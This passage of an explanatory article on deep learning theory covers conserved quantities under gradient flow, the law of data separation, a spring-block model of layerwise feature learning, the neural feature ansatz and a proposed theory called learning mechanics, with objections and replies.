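Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps, the left side is −½ times the rate of change of |w|² − |v|². That difference therefore stays constant during training on any dataset.

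Other symmetries also lead to conserved quantities. Adding the same number to every score that enters a softmax doesn't change the probabilities, so gradient flow conserves the sum of a classifier's class vectors. AdamW's rescaling breaks this symmetry, so the sum can drift and prevent full neural collapse.

The derivation also gives the size of the violations of the conservation laws. A training step of finite size η changes |w|² − |v|² by η²(|∇_w L|² − |∇_v L|²), and weight decay of strength γ shrinks the difference as e^(−2γt). Few regularities in deep learning have such explicit limits. But the conservation laws hold for any data, so on their own they can't explain which features a network learns.

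### The law of data separation

A classifier's layers gradually pull the classes apart. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured this with

D = tr(S_w·S_b⁺),

where S_w is the covariance within classes, S_b is the covariance between the class means, and S_b⁺ is its pseudoinverse (an inverse restricted to the directions in which the means differ). A small D means tight classes that are far apart. After l layers, they found

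D_l ≈ ρ^l·D₀,

so every layer reduces D by about the same factor ρ. In nine networks trained on images of clothing, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000. In a 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2 per cent of its original value.

The pattern appears only late in training, after a period in which the early layers are ahead. It vanishes without batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations. In residual networks it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it did not appear in the language model BERT. Simon and colleagues mention a related 2025 finding that each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of next-token error by about the same factor.

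He and Su showed that equal factors make a network robust. Two layers with factors of 0.2 and 0.2 reduce D as much as two with 0.1 and 0.4, because both pairs multiply to 0.04. If every factor rises by 0.01, the combined factor rises to 0.0441 for the equal pair and 0.0451 for the unequal pair. This robustness doesn't explain why training produces equal factors, because the loss doesn't reward it. He and Su call the mechanism that produces them perhaps the most pressing open question.

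*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar law for deep linear networks. The proof assumes that the training examples are nearly perpendicular and that the trained weights are as small as possible, close to low rank and balanced. "Balanced" means that the conserved difference between neighbouring layers is close to zero, which follows from gradient flow with small initial weights. The paper motivates the other two properties by known tendencies of gradient descent, but it does not derive them from training.

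The proof also concerns a different quantity, tr(S_w)/tr(S_b). Suppose two classes have means of −1 and 1 on the first axis, with a variance of 0.5 within each class. On the second axis, their means are equal and the variance within each class is 4. The ratio is then 4.5, while He and Su's D is 0.5 because it ignores the second axis. A linear layer that deletes the second axis cuts the ratio to 0.5 and leaves D unchanged. He and Su point out that linear maps barely affect their measure, so the nonlinear functions must be essential to their law. A theory of linear networks can't explain the role of those functions.

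### Springs and friction

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, emphasise that as many networks break the law as obey it. Using the logarithm of the simpler ratio, they found that stronger nonlinearity shifts separation to the later layers. Noise in training shifts it back, and with too much noise most of the separation happens in the early layers. Noise has this effect whether it comes from smaller batches, higher learning rates, random labels or dropout (switching off random neurons during training).

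They reproduce the pattern with a row of blocks joined by springs. A force pulls on the last block, and the length of each spring stands for the separation that one layer contributes. Friction plays the part of nonlinearity, and random shaking plays the part of noise. For three springs with a total length of 12, the model gives:

| Conditions | Spring lengths, first layer to last |
|---|---|
| no friction, no noise | 4, 4, 4 |
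| friction, no noise | 3, 4, 5 |
| friction, strong noise | 5, 4, 3 |

Friction at each block absorbs some of the pull, so less of it reaches the early springs. In the second row, the friction is just strong enough to make each spring one unit longer than the one before. Shaking helps the blocks slide. The third row also requires friction to be stronger against backward motion than against forward motion, and here it is three times as strong. Shi and colleagues justify this by noting that noise builds up from the early layers to the late ones.

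The model is phenomenological, since nobody has calculated a network's friction from its activation function. But it explains more than He and Su's formula, because it covers the exceptions and predicts how to remove them. In a convolutional network whose later layers did too much of the class separation, adding noise evened out the layers' contributions and improved accuracy on new images, as the model suggested. The evidence comes mostly from small image classifiers with similar layers.

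### The neural feature ansatz

An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution, which one justifies afterwards. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz in 2024 for a network's first layer:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The left side shows which input directions the first layer amplifies, and the right side shows which directions the final output depends on. The relation is plausible, because a network that ignores the background of a picture has no reason to amplify it. Simon and colleagues describe it as heuristic and inexact, but say that it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ strikingly well. Similar relations hold in deeper layers.

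In the solved linear network with balanced weights, the ansatz is right about the eigenvectors but wrong about the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. Both sides have the modes' input patterns as eigenvectors, but a mode of strength s has eigenvalue s on the left and s² on the right, so the left side is proportional to the square root of the right. For example, modes of strength 2 and 1 have eigenvalues in a ratio of 2 to 1 on the left and 4 to 1 on the right. With L balanced layers, the left side would be proportional to the L-th root of the right.

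Weight decay supplies part of an explanation for nonlinear networks. When training has settled, the gradient of the loss with respect to W₁ exactly offsets the decay term γW₁. Multiplying this balance by W₁ᵀ gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/γ)·average of (g·xᵀ),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. This equation pairs gradients with inputs, while the ansatz pairs gradients with gradients, so getting from one to the other takes a further assumption about how the two are related. The Canonical Representation Hypothesis provides such a relation, with loss gradients in place of output gradients, and its weaker version allows for powers like the square root. Simon and colleagues consider the existing explanations, including a 2025 paper by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, only partial.

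### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, learning mechanics. It would describe how a model moves through the space of its parameters, pushed by gradients, as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They set seven requirements:

| Requirement | What the theory should do |
|---|---|
| fundamental | start from the training procedure, and eventually derive any interim assumptions |
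| mathematical | make unambiguous quantitative statements |
| predictive | pass simple, repeatable experiments |
| comprehensive | cover training, representations and final weights in one picture |
| intuitive | prefer simple insight to technical complexity |
| useful | reduce trial and error, guide the design of datasets and support safety work |
| humble | state where it stops working |

The deep linear network does well on nearly all of these criteria, which suggests that they are easiest to satisfy in systems that few people need to understand. He and Su's law and the spring model are predictive and fairly intuitive but not fundamental.

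The theory of very wide networks provides the best example of a practical use. Engineers normally have to search for a good learning rate again whenever they change a model's width. Theorists worked out how each layer's settings must scale for a network to keep learning features at infinite width. In the resulting parameterization, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width changes, so engineers can tune it on a small model and use the same value for a large one.

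Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability rather than replace it. They propose that it should test the assumptions interpretability relies on: that features are directions, that they sit in identifiable parts of the model, that few are active at once, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. It should also explain how the mechanisms form during training. In return, interpretability researchers would supply well-defined phenomena to explain. This has already happened with the circle of months, which interpretability researchers found in language models and theorists then derived from word statistics.

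### Objections and replies

One objection is that averages over a whole network can't capture meaning. He and Su's D, for example, would be the same for a network that separates cats from dogs and one that separates healthy from diseased tissue, if the clusters had the same shape. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They note that nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, and that this is why people use deep learning. They propose studying networks at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology, and leaving meaning to the upper two.

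The linear network suggests that the boundary is less strict than that. One of its modes separates animals from plants because animals share properties, and the theory predicts when the network will learn the distinction. But a person still has to identify what the mode separates. That is easy with four items, but for a large model it would be as laborious as labelling latents.

A second objection is that theorists study the limits they can solve, which may leave out what matters. This has already happened with the "lazy" limit, which theorists can solve almost completely but which contains no feature learning. Suppose a network of width n adds up its neurons' contributions and divides by √n. If all the neurons shift in a helpful direction, each has to change by only about 1/√n (0.01 at a width of 10,000) to move the output by 1. At infinite width this change shrinks to zero, so the representations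 stay as they were at the start of training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that real networks often operate far from this limit.

Simon and colleagues reply that the mistake was the choice of limit. If the output is divided by n instead, each neuron has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, and the network learns features even at infinite width. Theorists can also keep the width finite. In *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning* (2023), Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel found that the layers of some trained nonlinear networks affect one another only through their similarity kernels, which adapt to the data at finite width and stay fixed in the lazy limit.

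The reply is convincing about width, but the same choice comes up for depth. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth leads to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't clear which limit matters more. They also acknowledge that no general solvable model yet combines nonlinear training with nonlinear functions of the data. They expect a theory of language models to take a long time and hope that theories of individual components will be useful before then.

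The last objection is to the comparison with physics. If Saphra's evolutionary view is right, explanations may depend on accidents of training that no general law predicts. Simon and colleagues cite Saphra with approval and want learning mechanics to play the role that evolution plays in biology. The two positions are compatible for the linear network, because its solution describes how modes appear in a predictable order during training. They would conflict if two training runs on the same data produced importantly different mechanisms.

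Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of learning, though some critics say it needs the theory of data more. They list a theory of natural data among their ten open problems. In the linear network with whitened inputs, the data affect training only through the correlations between inputs and outputs, so two datasets with the same correlations produce the same network from the same initial weights. For a transformer trained on text, nobody knows which statistics of the data would be enough to determine the trained network.
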